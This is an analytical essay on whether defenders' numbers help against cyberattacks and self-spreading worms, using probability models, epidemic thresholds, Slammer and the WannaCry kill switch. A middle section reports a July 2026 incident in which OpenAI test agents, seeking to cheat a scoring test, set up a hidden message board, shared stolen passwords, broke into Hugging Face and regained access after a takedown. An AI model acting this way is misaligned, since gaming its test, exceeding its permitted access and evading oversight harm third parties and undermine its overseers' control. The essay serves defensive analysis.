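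A layer of defence that always fails eventually can still be useful if it delays the intruder long enough for someone to notice. If defenders detect intruders at rate λ and each layer takes time τ to get past, the chance of passing n layers unnoticed is e^(−λτn). With λτ equal to 1 and 20 layers, about one attempt in 485 million gets through. If the detection rate halves, about one in 22,000 does. At least one of a million attempts would then almost certainly succeed, whereas all of them would almost certainly have failed at the original rate. The defenders would need 40 layers to return to the original odds.

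More defenders can help a lot here if they speed up detection, for instance by checking alerts that nobody had time to read. If both sides speed up by the same factor, each attempt has the same chance of success as before, but the attacker can fit more attempts into a month. Lohn thinks it is hard to predict which side AI will speed up more. Defenders can slow some things down by requiring a person's approval for risky actions or locking an account after failed logins. Intruders also often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

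Suppose the attacker learns from failure, so that once it has beaten a layer, that layer stays beaten. The expected number of failed attempts before all n layers fall is then n(1 − p)/p, which is 190 for ten layers that each fail one time in twenty. Adding another ten layers only doubles that number. Because layers no longer multiply the attacker's work, the defence depends on catching the attacker during those attempts. If each attempt goes unnoticed with probability u, the chance of getting through every layer undetected is u^(n(1 − p)/p), which again shrinks very fast as layers are added.

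Lohn gives an example with 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, each taking about 20 attempts to break. If the defenders notice one attempt in 20, the chance of even one breach is below 5 per cent. Doubling the layers, the difficulty of each layer or the detection rate cuts that chance to around one in a hundred million, whereas doubling the attackers raises it only to about 9 per cent.

All of this depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose one administrator's password opens all six of the layers that each stop nine attempts in ten, and one attempt in a thousand finds it. The chance of getting through rises from one in a million to slightly over one in a thousand, so the six layers protect no better than three independent layers would. Removing the shared password would help more than adding layers, which would make almost no difference. Layers built on copies of one AI model could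 also share a fault.

The attempts may not be independent either, which helps the defender. If a thousand copies of an AI system all try the same trick, they may be little more effective than one. Lohn also leaves out a benefit of repair: changing a password because of one attacker makes the old one useless to every other attacker who has stolen it. He leaves out cooperation between attackers too, which would help them. He reasons that they would be reluctant to share what they learn, because defenders might be listening and could then fix the weakness.

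### Removing what the attacker needs

An intruder needs valid passwords, a computer to work from and a way to send commands. Defenders who take these away can stop an attack that the intruder has to sustain, without having to defeat the intruder separately on every machine the attack has reached.

In January 2021, police forces in Europe and North America took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected machines. That April, an update from the police removed Emotet from those machines. By November it was spreading again with the help of another botnet, TrickBot.

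A takedown that leaves the operators free therefore stops the botnet only temporarily. Suppose the operators need R months to rebuild, and defenders then need T months to find and seize the new servers. The botnet runs for a fraction T/(T + R) of the time. If R is two and T is ten, it runs for 83 per cent of the time. If more investigators cut T to two months, it runs for half. Extra defenders keep reducing this fraction as long as they make the next takedown faster.

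### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were an unusually large attacker-sustained force. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, and many agents given one of those tasks looked for a way to cheat.

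Greenblatt investigated the episode at OpenAI's offices with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the 1,200 or so agents that cheated together had turned a software server inside OpenAI into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. The 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had not intended any of this.

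The agents concentrated their numbers very quickly. Early on 11 July, about a fifth of those on the board were taking part in the attack. Then one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, another reproduced it and posted the method, and hundreds stopped their other work to join in. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board took part. Unlike guards at separate posts, they had no distance to travel and didn't ask anyone's permission. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

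*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July. That is an average of more than 160 an hour for four and a half days. A human team could automate some of this but would struggle to keep choosing new steps at that rate.

These agents also shared what they learned, which Lohn's model leaves out. When one found working Hugging Face passwords on 10 July, it posted them to the board immediately. Some risked failing their own test by taking part in experiments so that the others could learn from the results. If 700 attackers share everything, once one breaks a layer, all of them can get through it, and catching one doesn't take away what the rest have learned. But the agents sometimes duplicated work or got into conflicts, and by 13 July they still hadn't found the general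 method of cheating they wanted. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

For all their numbers, the agents depended on a few things that other people controlled:

- OpenAI's computers, which ran the agents
- the message board, through which they shared passwords and methods
- stolen passwords for Hugging Face and other services
- a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented, which they used as a base for the attack
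- a storage account on another company's service, where they kept files

OpenAI had chances to cut off the first two before the attack began. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an earlier run of the same test. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic made the server unavailable. OpenAI took the server offline the next day and replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

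A new board was running by 8 July. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. As with Emotet, the takedown removed the infrastructure but left the operators able to rebuild, though here rebuilding took about a day. OpenAI notes that its internal model had been trained while an earlier board was available, which may be why its agents found a replacement so quickly. The OpenAI leaders responsible for handling such incidents had not yet understood how significant the messages were.

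Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals led the company to the intrusion. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a further alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems led OpenAI to investigate. The next day, its staff found stolen Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI thus learned that its own agents were responsible a week after the attack ended.

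The biggest drop in the agents' activity came at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators. Hugging Face's defenders didn't cause this. Greenblatt doesn't know what did, but thinks an outside process probably shut the agents down before they could finish. The agents had found little that would help them fool the test. On 13 July Hugging Face cancelled the passwords and asked Modal to lock the remaining agents out of the rented machine. One agent mistook the resulting error for a sign that the server was overloaded and decided to wait.

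The attack on Hugging Face ended as an attacker-sustained attack should. The agents left no copies of themselves there that could continue without them, so the attack faded when most of the agents stopped and ended when the rest lost access. An AI-driven worm running on Hugging Face's own machines would have kept running after the processes at OpenAI stopped.

On 19 July, in a separate test, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had stored on the server and used them to regain administrator access to it. The next day OpenAI stopped the test, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of models responsible for most of the attack, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

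The many-defenders argument assumes there are few attackers. AI makes that assumption much less safe, because one organisation can start tens of thousands of agents for an ordinary test, and a criminal group with enough money or stolen computing power might start thousands. Defenders can start more agents too. If both sides can, the number of people matters less than how much computing power each side can bring to the target and how soon.

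Greenblatt's investigation gives some idea of how much time and computing this takes defenders. Three people had six days to make sense of roughly 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI and left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't catch for a while. About 5 per cent of the attackers had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them about what the other attackers did. More copies of the model would have finished the reading sooner but would not have provided an independent check.

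## How fast spread outruns a response

Greenblatt's team had six days to study an attack that was already over. In that time, an outbreak that doubled every three days would have quadrupled. Whether extra defenders can keep up with a self-propagating attack depends on how quickly their task grows.

### Response capacity and doubling time

Suppose defenders face c new cases a day when an outbreak begins, and the daily number doubles every T days. After t days they face c × 2^(t/T) new cases a day. Their response capacity, K, is the number of new cases they can find and deal with in a day. The outbreak overtakes them when c × 2^(t/T) = K, which happens after this many days:

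t = T × log₂(K/c)

The term log₂(K/c) is the number of doublings it takes to get from c to K. A doubling time of three days is realistic for a fast-spreading disease. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about that often before people began keeping their distance. Starting from one new case a day, the formula gives:

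| Response capacity (new cases a day) | Days until the outbreak overtakes it |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 20 |
| 1,000 | About 30 |
| 10,000 | About 40 |
| 100,000 | About 50 |

If cases double every three days and each defender can handle one a day, 1,000 defenders can keep up for about 30 days and 10,000 for about 40. Multiplying the number of defenders by ten always adds about 3.3 doubling times, because log₂(10) is about 3.3. A detection delay of more than ten days therefore leaves 10,000 defenders worse off than 1,000 who detected the outbreak promptly.

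Even after defenders act, the effects take time to appear. Pellis and colleagues found that distancing measures typically took at least nine days to show up in the case numbers, during which confirmed cases could grow eightfold. If the first measures were too weak, officials would have to start again with a much larger outbreak.

Slowing the spread helps more than adding defenders, because the time the defenders can keep up is proportional to the doubling time, T, but grows only with the logarithm of their capacity, K. If the doubling time rises from three days to six, a capacity of 1,000 lasts 60 days instead of 30. The defenders would need a capacity of about a million to last 60 days at the original speed.

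The formula also assumes that K stays fixed, which may be wrong if defenders can recruit people or start more copies of an AI system. Suppose their capacity starts above c and doubles every D days. If D is no longer than T, the outbreak never overtakes them. If D is longer, it overtakes them after log₂(K/c) ÷ (1/T − 1/D) days, where K is now the starting capacity. With T at three days, a capacity of 1,000 that doubles every six days stays ahead of the outbreak for 60 days. Being able to add defenders quickly could therefore matter more than having many at launch, provided that the new ones have enough computing power and permission to work where the cases are.

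This limit applies to work that defenders do case by case. Someone who finds a way to stop every copy at once, as a researcher did with the WannaCry worm in 2017, doesn't face it.

### The containment threshold

So far the defenders have dealt with cases without slowing the spread, like a hospital that admits patients after they have infected their families.

Now suppose they isolate patients or disconnect infected machines early enough to prevent a share p of transmission. Each case would have infected R others, so it now infects R × (1 − p) on average. The outbreak shrinks if:

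R × (1 − p) < 1

If each infection causes R new ones on average, the spread shrinks only when defenders prevent a fraction p > 1 − 1/R of transmission. They have to prevent more than a third at an R of 1.5 and more than two thirds at an R of 3.

Finding that share of the cases isn't enough, because an infected person or machine may infect others before anyone intervenes. If defenders find 80 per cent of cases and prevent 75 per cent of the infections that each would have caused, p is only 60 per cent. That lowers an R of 1.5 to 0.6, but it lowers an R of 3 only to 1.2, so that outbreak keeps growing. Adding defenders helps only if they find more of the cases or reach them sooner.

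Getting R well below the threshold of 1 also helps. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* discusses relaxing restrictions over Christmas 2020 using a simple model in which the speed of growth or decline is proportional to R − 1. In that model, one day of growth at an R of 2 takes five days to undo at an R of 0.8.

If defenders can prevent enough transmission, the outcome depends on whether they start while the outbreak is within their capacity. Suppose R is 3 and defenders prevent 80 per cent of the spread from each case they handle, but can handle only 1,000 cases per round of infection. Those 1,000 cases infect 600 people, and every case the defenders miss infects three.

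- **Starting from 1,100 new cases:** the 100 missed cases infect 300 people, so the next round has 900 new cases. The defenders can now deal with all of them, and the round after that has 540.
- **Starting from 1,300 new cases:** the 300 missed cases infect 900 people, so the next round has 1,500 new cases. Then come 2,100 and 3,900, with faster growth each time because the defenders miss a larger share.

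The dividing line here is 1,200 new cases a round. In general it is K × Rp/(R − 1), where K is the capacity per round and p is the share of spread that defenders prevent from each case they reach. This formula holds as long as p is above 1 − 1/R. Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021), in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, found the same kind of accelerating failure in simulated epidemics once cases exceeded the supply of tests.

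Ten times as many defenders can stop an outbreak ten times as large, but an outbreak left alone grows that much in 3.3 doubling times. The number of defenders matters most when the outbreak is close to the largest size they can stop. If it is much smaller, a smaller team would also have succeeded, and if it is much larger, doubling the team may make little difference.

### Standing defence and the vulnerable population

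If standing defence perfectly protects a random share v of the population, each case infects R × (1 − v) others, so preventing a large outbreak requires v to be above 1 − 1/R. This is the same fraction as before, but it now applies to everyone the attack could reach. With a million vulnerable computers and an R of 3, defenders have to patch about 667,000 in advance, while mobilised defenders who catch the outbreak early may have to deal with only a few hundred.

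The number of attackers makes little difference. If fifty people release the same worm instead of one, the worm starts with fifty infected machines and gains a head start of about 5.6 doublings, but R and the number of patches needed stay the same. Increasing the number of vulnerable computers from one million to two million would add a lot of work. A worm that tries addresses at random would hit a vulnerable machine twice as often, so R would rise from 3 to 6, and defenders would need to patch five sixths of the two million machines, or about 1.67 million. With either one million or two million vulnerable machines, defenders have to get the number left unpatched below about 333,000.

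For a very contagious disease, the share of people who must be vaccinated to stop the spread can be close to everyone. *Microbial Primer* (King, Saad-Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of around 80 per cent for smallpox and 95 per cent for measles. These thresholds come from simple models. *The impact of household structure on disease-induced herd immunity* notes that the standard formula assumes a perfect vaccine and recipients chosen at random. If a vaccine fully protects only 90 per cent of recipients, stopping a disease with an R of 3 means vaccinating 74 per cent of the population instead of 67.

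This weakens the many-defenders argument where it relies on counting the two sides. Even with a thousand well-behaved AI systems for every harmful one, many machines may still lack the patch.

### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began infecting machines shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take about a second, during the first minute. The worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines altogether.

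At that speed, ten times as many defenders would gain about 28 seconds, a thousand times as many would gain 85 seconds, and a million times as many would gain less than three minutes. The Code Red worm of 2001 had a doubling time of about 37 minutes, so a tenfold increase in defenders would have gained about two hours against it.

Slammer spread so fast because it was only 376 bytes long and could infect a machine running Microsoft's SQL Server database software with a single packet of data. An infected machine could send out copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, on average about 4,000 a second in the early phase, whereas Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried. After about three minutes, infected machines were together trying more than 55 million addresses a second. Growth then slowed, mainly because they were competing for bandwidth.

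Within an hour, which is fast by ordinary standards, many sites were blocking the type of traffic that carried Slammer. They could do this without much disruption because the worm happened to use a network port with few other important uses. If it had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. The filters relieved the congestion, but by then Slammer had infected almost every machine it could.

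Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) conclude in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that system administrators could not conceivably respond to such a worm in time, and that defences have to be automatic. They also point out that Slammer's continuing traffic revealed the attack. If the copies had stopped transmitting after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and defenders might never have found some infected machines. Slammer carried no code intended to cause damage, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

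Microsoft had released a patch the year before. Patched machines were safe, but patching most machines would not necessarily have stopped the worm from spreading among the rest. Each copy initially infected about seven machines a minute. At that rate, a machine left running for an hour would infect 420 others, and stopping a worm with an R of 420 requires protecting 99.8 per cent of the vulnerable population. This is only a rough illustration, since the real copies soon ran short of bandwidth and new victims. Against a worm this fast, patching mainly benefits the patched machines themselves.

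### How quickly an automatic defence must react

Before Slammer, some of the same researchers had worked out what an automatic defence would need to achieve. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. In the simulation, each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. Of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses, 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines.

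The simulations tested two defences, blacklisting and content filtering. Blacklisting blocks traffic from the addresses of infected machines, so defenders need a new entry for every infection. Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains a recognisable piece of the worm, so one filter covers every copy. In the initial tests, every uninfected machine on the internet applied the defence as soon as news of an infection arrived. The reaction time covered everything from detecting the infection to activating the block.

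The researchers ran each case at least 100 times and looked at the infection level that 95 per cent of the runs stayed below after 24 hours. They avoided averages because a few chance hits early on can give a worm a large head start. With no defence, the worm had infected an average of 55 per cent of vulnerable machines after four hours, but the level that 95 per cent of runs stayed below was 80 per cent.

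To keep infections below 1 per cent, defenders had to react within 20 minutes if they used blacklisting and within two hours if they used content filtering. The blacklisting limit is 20 minutes because an infected machine making ten attempts a second takes about that long on average to hit a vulnerable one. If defenders blacklist it sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering allows more time because defenders don't have to catch each new copy separately.

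Faster worms left much less time to respond. When each infected machine tried 100 addresses a second, defenders had to start blacklisting within three minutes or filtering within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10 per cent. At 1,000 addresses a second, they had to start filtering within about two minutes. Slammer tried addresses at about four times that rate but had roughly a fifth as many vulnerable machines to find, so defenders would have had about the same amount of time to start filtering it.

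These results assume that the whole internet takes part. To test partial coverage, the researchers mapped the machines that Code Red had infected onto the internet's actual network connections from July 2001. They kept the worm at ten attempts a second and the reaction time at two hours, and compared filtering by customer networks, such as companies, with filtering by the best-connected internet providers:

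| Who filters | Vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 75 per cent of customer networks | More than 25 per cent |
| The 20 best-connected providers | A minority |
| The 40 best-connected providers | Less than 5 per cent |

A few well-placed defenders can limit a spreading attack more than thousands elsewhere. A customer network can filter only its own traffic, while a large provider also filters traffic passing between other networks. When half of all customer networks filtered traffic, more than 5,000 in total, they limited infections much less effectively than the 100 best-connected providers did.

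Even those 100 providers could not contain a worm that made 100 attempts a second, which could reach 18 per cent of vulnerable machines within a day however fast the filters reacted. The providers covered 99.7 per cent of the routes between networks and 98.9 per cent of those between individual machines, but infected machines kept sending attempts over the remaining routes. Without filtering, such a worm would double about every minute and a half. If 1.1 per cent of its attempts got through, it would double roughly every two hours, or about eleven times in a day. Filtering slowed the worm but did not bring R below 1, so somebody still had to clean or patch the machines. After Code Red, most owners took sixteen days to fix the vulnerability.

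The advantage of content filtering also depends on a worm's copies looking alike. If each copy changed its own code, defenders might need a separate signature for every infected machine, and filtering would work no better than blacklisting. An AI-driven worm that varies its method for each target could cause the same problem.

### Saturation, clustering and changing behaviour

The capacity formula assumes that doubling continues, but an attack eventually runs short of victims. *Internet Quarantine* allows for this with a standard equation, in which i is the share of vulnerable machines already infected and β is the rate at which each copy hits vulnerable machines:

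di/dt = βi(1 − i)

While i is small, the last term is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Once half the machines have the worm, half of the hits are wasted on machines that already have it. The number of new cases therefore peaks, and may never exceed a large enough response capacity. The outbreak can still infect most of the population. *SEIR+D epidemic modeling of infectious disease dynamics in Ebolowa* simulates an uncontrolled disease with an R of 3 in a Cameroonian town. In the simulation, the epidemic began to decline only when a third of the population remained susceptible, and 91 per cent of the town had caught the disease within 180 days.

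The formula also assumes that every contact is equally likely. People mostly meet the same relatives and colleagues, so a disease may soon have few people left to infect within a household and spread more slowly than R suggests. But this clustering can also leave gaps in standing defence. If R is 3, a country where 90 per cent of people are immune is well above the 67 per cent threshold. But if only 40 per cent of people in a community within it are immune, and its members mostly meet one another, the local R is 1.8 and a large outbreak is still possible.

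Some people also infect far more others than average. King and colleagues explain that this variation makes an outbreak more likely to die out at the start, since most cases infect few people, but can make it grow faster if it survives. Defenders who can tell where most of the spread is likely to happen can prevent more transmission with the same capacity by concentrating on those people or places.

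Finally, people change their behaviour when they notice the danger. Pellis and colleagues found that COVID-19's doubling times lengthened as physical distancing took effect, so defenders have more time than a fixed T would suggest. With a three-day doubling time, people can still adapt while most of the population is uninfected, but Slammer had reached most of the computers it infected before anyone could have told their owners what to do.

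## The WannaCry kill switch and the value of many searchers

Slammer had reached most of its victims before anyone could respond. Fourteen years later, a researcher stopped another worm, WannaCry, on its first afternoon by registering a domain name, without knowing that this would stop it.

Registering the domain worked because every copy of WannaCry had the same flaw. Looking for such a flaw is a best-shot problem, since one discovery can protect everyone. More searchers should find a flaw sooner, so having many defenders seems more likely to help with this search than with any other work against a self-propagating attack.

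### The events of 12 May 2017

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts its victims' files and demands payment to unlock them, in this case $300 in bitcoin. It entered Windows computers through a vulnerability in their file-sharing software, using a tool called EternalBlue. The tool allegedly came from the US National Security Agency, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked it. Microsoft had released a patch for the vulnerability two months before the attack.

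Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, had taken that week off. He described the day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), published under his online name. Times here are in UTC, which was an hour behind British time that day.

Hutchins used records of internet queries to date the start of the attack to about 08:00. Lee, Mercer and colleagues, of Cisco's security research group Talos, put the first query for the kill-switch domain at 07:24. Hutchins woke at about 09:00, saw nothing unusual on a site where British organisations share news of computer threats, and went out to lunch. When he got home at about 13:30, the site was full of reports from the National Health Service (NHS). Systems were failing all over the country at once, which he doubted malicious emails could explain. Another researcher, Kafeine, helped him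 get a copy of the worm. He ran it on a test machine, immediately saw it contact the domain, which nobody owned, and registered it. In *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*, Neino (2017), the chief executive of Kryptos Logic, put the registration at about 14:00.

While the registration was still taking effect, Hutchins ran the worm again. It encrypted his dummy files and began contacting random internet addresses. A Talos analyst asked for his copy of the worm but couldn't get it to do anything. Neither of them realised that the domain was live by then, which made the worm exit as soon as it started. Hutchins spent the next few hours keeping his servers from overloading and building a live map of the infections.

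At 17:23 Hutchins asked a colleague to check whether the worm would switch to other domains. About five minutes later the colleague reported that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Kafeine then showed Hutchins a new post by Darien Huss of the security company Proofpoint, who had found that registering the domain prevented the encryption. Hutchins ran the worm again and nothing happened. He then blocked his test machine from reaching the domain, and this time the worm encrypted the files, which confirmed Huss's finding. Hutchins had registered the domain about six hours after WannaCry began spreading, and he learned what effect this had another three and a half hours later.

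The official response was slower. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), NHS England declared a major incident at 15:00, about an hour after the researcher registered the domain, and activated its emergency plans at 17:45. The *Investigation* puts the researcher's activation of the kill switch in the evening, but that is when people learned of its effect. The worm locked 34 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, out of some of their machines. Of these, 29 were in two regions, North and Midlands & East. NHS England believes those regions suffered most because the worm hit them early in the day, before the domain was registered.

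### Why a reply from the domain stopped the worm

Each new copy of WannaCry began by trying to open a web page at the domain. It exited if the connection succeeded; otherwise it installed itself, looked for other machines to infect and encrypted the files. Before the registration, every attempt failed because the domain didn't exist. Afterwards, a Kryptos Logic server answered, so new copies exited.

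One registration was enough because the address was the same in every copy. Mackenzie notes in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the security company Sophos, that the worm did not alter its own file as it spread. Machines infected before the registration could keep scanning for others to infect until they restarted or the worm's 24-hour limit ran out. But wherever the domain was reachable, the copies they planted exited at once, so newly infected machines did not spread the worm and R for them fell to about zero.

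Researchers have suggested two reasons for the check. It may have been a deliberate kill switch, so that the worm's creators could stop it if it spread out of control. Or it may have been meant to avoid analysis. Researchers often run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and some sandboxes answer every web request so that the program appears to be online. A reply from an unregistered domain would reveal such a sandbox, and the worm would exit before anyone saw what it did.

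Hutchins and Mackenzie both favour the second explanation. Necurs, another malicious program, uses a safer version of the same trick. It queries five random domains and exits if they all return the same address, so nobody can stop it by registering one fixed domain. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds neither explanation satisfactory. Malware authors know that researchers quickly register such domains, and they have better ways to detect a sandbox or to build a switch that only they can use. On either explanation, WannaCry's authors made a mistake that defenders can't count on the next attacker repeating.

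### How much of it was luck

Hutchins found the domain through routine work. His job was to look for ways to track and perhaps stop botnets, and he had registered several thousand unowned domains in the previous year. He would point each domain at a sinkhole, a server that collects the traffic from infected machines, and use the data to warn victims. Then he would study the program for a weakness that might let him take control of the botnet. With WannaCry, registering the domain turned out to be enough to stop the spread.

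Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, disliked the story that he was an accidental hero. In *WannaCry* (2017), a post from two weeks after the attack, the company insists that he registered the domain deliberately, though nobody had at first assumed it was a kill switch. Grooten thinks somebody was bound to register it, since researchers so commonly register domains they find in malware, and that Hutchins just happened to be first.

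The domain was easy to find. Some people thought it suspicious that Hutchins had found it first, so scrapbird, in *On why MalwareTech was the first to find the WannaCry killswitch*, showed three places where an analyst would see it: the list of readable text in the program, the record of its network traffic and the function that runs first. The demonstration used a slightly later version of the worm, but the domain was in the same place in both. In *WannaCry* (msuiche, 2017), the researcher Matt Suiche says he found that later version's domain in less than a minute once he had a copy.

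If Hutchins had stayed longer at lunch, someone else would probably have registered the domain that day. This supports the many-defenders argument, though the defenders who mattered were a fairly small group who knew how to examine malware and routinely registered domains. They also relied on one another. Kafeine helped Hutchins get a copy of the worm, and Huss's post corrected a mistake that might otherwise have led Kryptos Logic to take the domain down again.

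Luck mattered more in the effect of registering the domain. The colleague's first reading was wrong about WannaCry, but an attacker could write a worm that encrypts everything when its domain replies. When more searchers are free to act on what they find, one of them is more likely to do harm. Testing a fix on an isolated machine first reduces this risk, but the worm keeps spreading during the test.

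### How many infections the switch prevented

The estimates come mainly from Kryptos Logic, which counted the contacts its server received. They don't all measure the same thing:

| Estimate from | What the switch had stopped so far |
|---|---|
| May 2017 | 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections |
| June 2017 | Over 60 million attempts, which could have affected at least 10 to 15 million separate systems |
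| December 2017 | About 900 million attempts |

The last figure comes from Kryptos Logic's end-of-year post, *WannaCry* (2017), which warns that the figure counts attempts, not machines. One unpatched computer could be counted many times because neighbouring infected computers kept breaking into it. A press release from the US House Science Committee (2017) blurred the distinction by reporting 10 to 15 million "unique worldwide systems infections and reinfections".

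For the May estimate, the company had found about 727,000 internet addresses that probably belonged to victims. Because many computers can share one address, and one computer can use several over two weeks, the company had to make assumptions to estimate the number of computers, such as that a typical computer restarts one to three times a day. It concluded that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the registration and reached another two to three million afterwards without harming them. A month later, Neino put the number disrupted before the registration much higher, at one to two million.

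We can't tell from these numbers how many people would have lost their files without the switch. People notice when their files are encrypted, and many would have unplugged their machines or installed the patch, whereas harmless infections could repeat for months. But without the switch, each new victim would have infected others. The registration probably saved at least hundreds of thousands of machines in the first two weeks, but the larger figures are too uncertain to rely on.

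At one organisation, Kryptos Logic saw a single infection on 18 May and nearly 150,000 contacts with the kill-switch domain by 25 May, from which it inferred that at least 15,000 machines were infected. In England, the National Audit Office reports that 92 more NHS organisations had contacted the domain by mid-September. Some were probably infected after the domain was registered, and so escaped encryption, while others may only have been checking the domain as part of their security work.

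### A model of the search

In a simple model of how the number of searchers affects discovery time, n people look for the flaw independently, and each finds it at the same constant rate of s per hour, however long they have already been looking. The group then finds it at a rate of ns per hour, so the mean time to discovery is 1/(ns) hours, and the chance that nobody has found it after t hours is e^(−nst).

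Meanwhile the worm spreads from one machine at growth rate g, so after t hours it has infected e^(gt) machines. Averaging this over every possible discovery time gives the expected number infected at discovery:

E = ∫₀^∞ ns × e^(−nst) × e^(gt) dt = ns/(ns − g)

The formula works only if ns is greater than g. Otherwise the number of infections grows at least as fast as the chance of a long search shrinks, and the average number of infections is limited only by the supply of victims.

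Suppose one searcher would need 1,000 hours on average to find a flaw, so s is 0.001, and the worm doubles every hour, so g is about 0.69. The threshold is then about 693 searchers. With 1,000 searchers, the expected number infected when the flaw is found is about 3.3. A group of 100 searchers is far below the threshold.

Even 100 searchers would often succeed early. They have an even chance of finding the flaw within seven hours, when the worm has reached about 120 machines. The average is so high because the search occasionally takes much longer. The chance that infections pass some number x before anyone finds the flaw is x^(−ns/g). If there are a million vulnerable machines, and the worm keeps doubling until it has them all, the results are:

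| Searchers | Mean time to discovery | Chance that the worm infects all million first | Expected number infected at discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 hours | 14 per cent | About 159,000 |
| 200 | 5 hours | 1.9 per cent | About 26,000 |
| 500 | 2 hours | 1 in 21,000 | About 166 |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 1 in 450 million | About 3.3 |

Doubling the number of searchers squares the chance of the worst outcome, which makes a small chance far smaller. Defenders who handle cases one by one gain much less from extra numbers, since ten times as many can keep up for only 3.3 more doubling times. If the model's assumptions hold, having many defenders can be decisive against a self-propagating attack after launch.

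### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, the search starts at the first infection, but people can't look for a flaw in a worm they haven't noticed. A delay of d hours multiplies the expected number of infections by e^(gd). With hourly doubling, a six-hour delay multiplies it by 64, so 1,000 searchers would find the flaw after about 210 infections instead of 3.3.

The main delay with WannaCry came before Hutchins saw the reports from the NHS. The worm had been spreading for about six hours by then, and he registered the kill-switch domain about half an hour later. Ten times as many people examining the code from 13:30 could have saved half an hour at most. A few more people watching for odd reports in the morning, with a copy of the worm to pass on, might have saved several hours.

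Searchers also differ in skill. If each finds the answer at their own rate, the group's rate is the sum of the individual rates, so one expert who needs an hour on average contributes as much as 1,000 people who each need 1,000 hours. Hutchins and Suiche found their domains almost as soon as they had a copy. One or two people with the right experience were enough, so WannaCry is weak evidence that defenders need large numbers. Neino told Congress that such people are scarce. AI could change this if it makes expert searchers easy to copy.

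But copies are not independent searchers. Suppose 1,000 copies of one AI model look for the flaw, and in one outbreak out of ten it is of a kind that the model can't recognise. In that outbreak the worm infects all million machines, so the average over many outbreaks is at least 100,000 however many copies are searching. More generally, if q is the chance that none of the searchers can succeed and M is the number of vulnerable machines, the expected number infected is about:

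(1 − q) × ns/(ns − g) + qM

If q is 0.1 and M is one million, increasing the number of searchers from 1,000 to 2,000 saves fewer than two machines on average. Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.05, perhaps by including people or a different model in the search, saves about 50,000 machines.

The same formula applies if q is the chance that the worm has no such flaw. Attackers can increase that chance by searching their own program before launch. If they spend m searcher-hours on it at the same rate s, the probability that they miss a flaw is e^(−sm). If s is 0.001, that probability falls to 0.7 per cent after 5,000 searcher-hours, which 1,000 AI agents could complete in five hours. So if attackers have the same tools as the defenders and take the time to use them, even many AI searchers may have no flaw left to find after launch.

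### What the switch didn't fix

The model also assumes that the fix reaches every copy. Hutchins's registration of the domain nearly did, because the machines' owners didn't have to do anything, but it worked only on machines that could reach the domain. Kryptos Logic warned that some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked it. Blocking it to protect customers would have made the worm's check fail and let the encryption go ahead.

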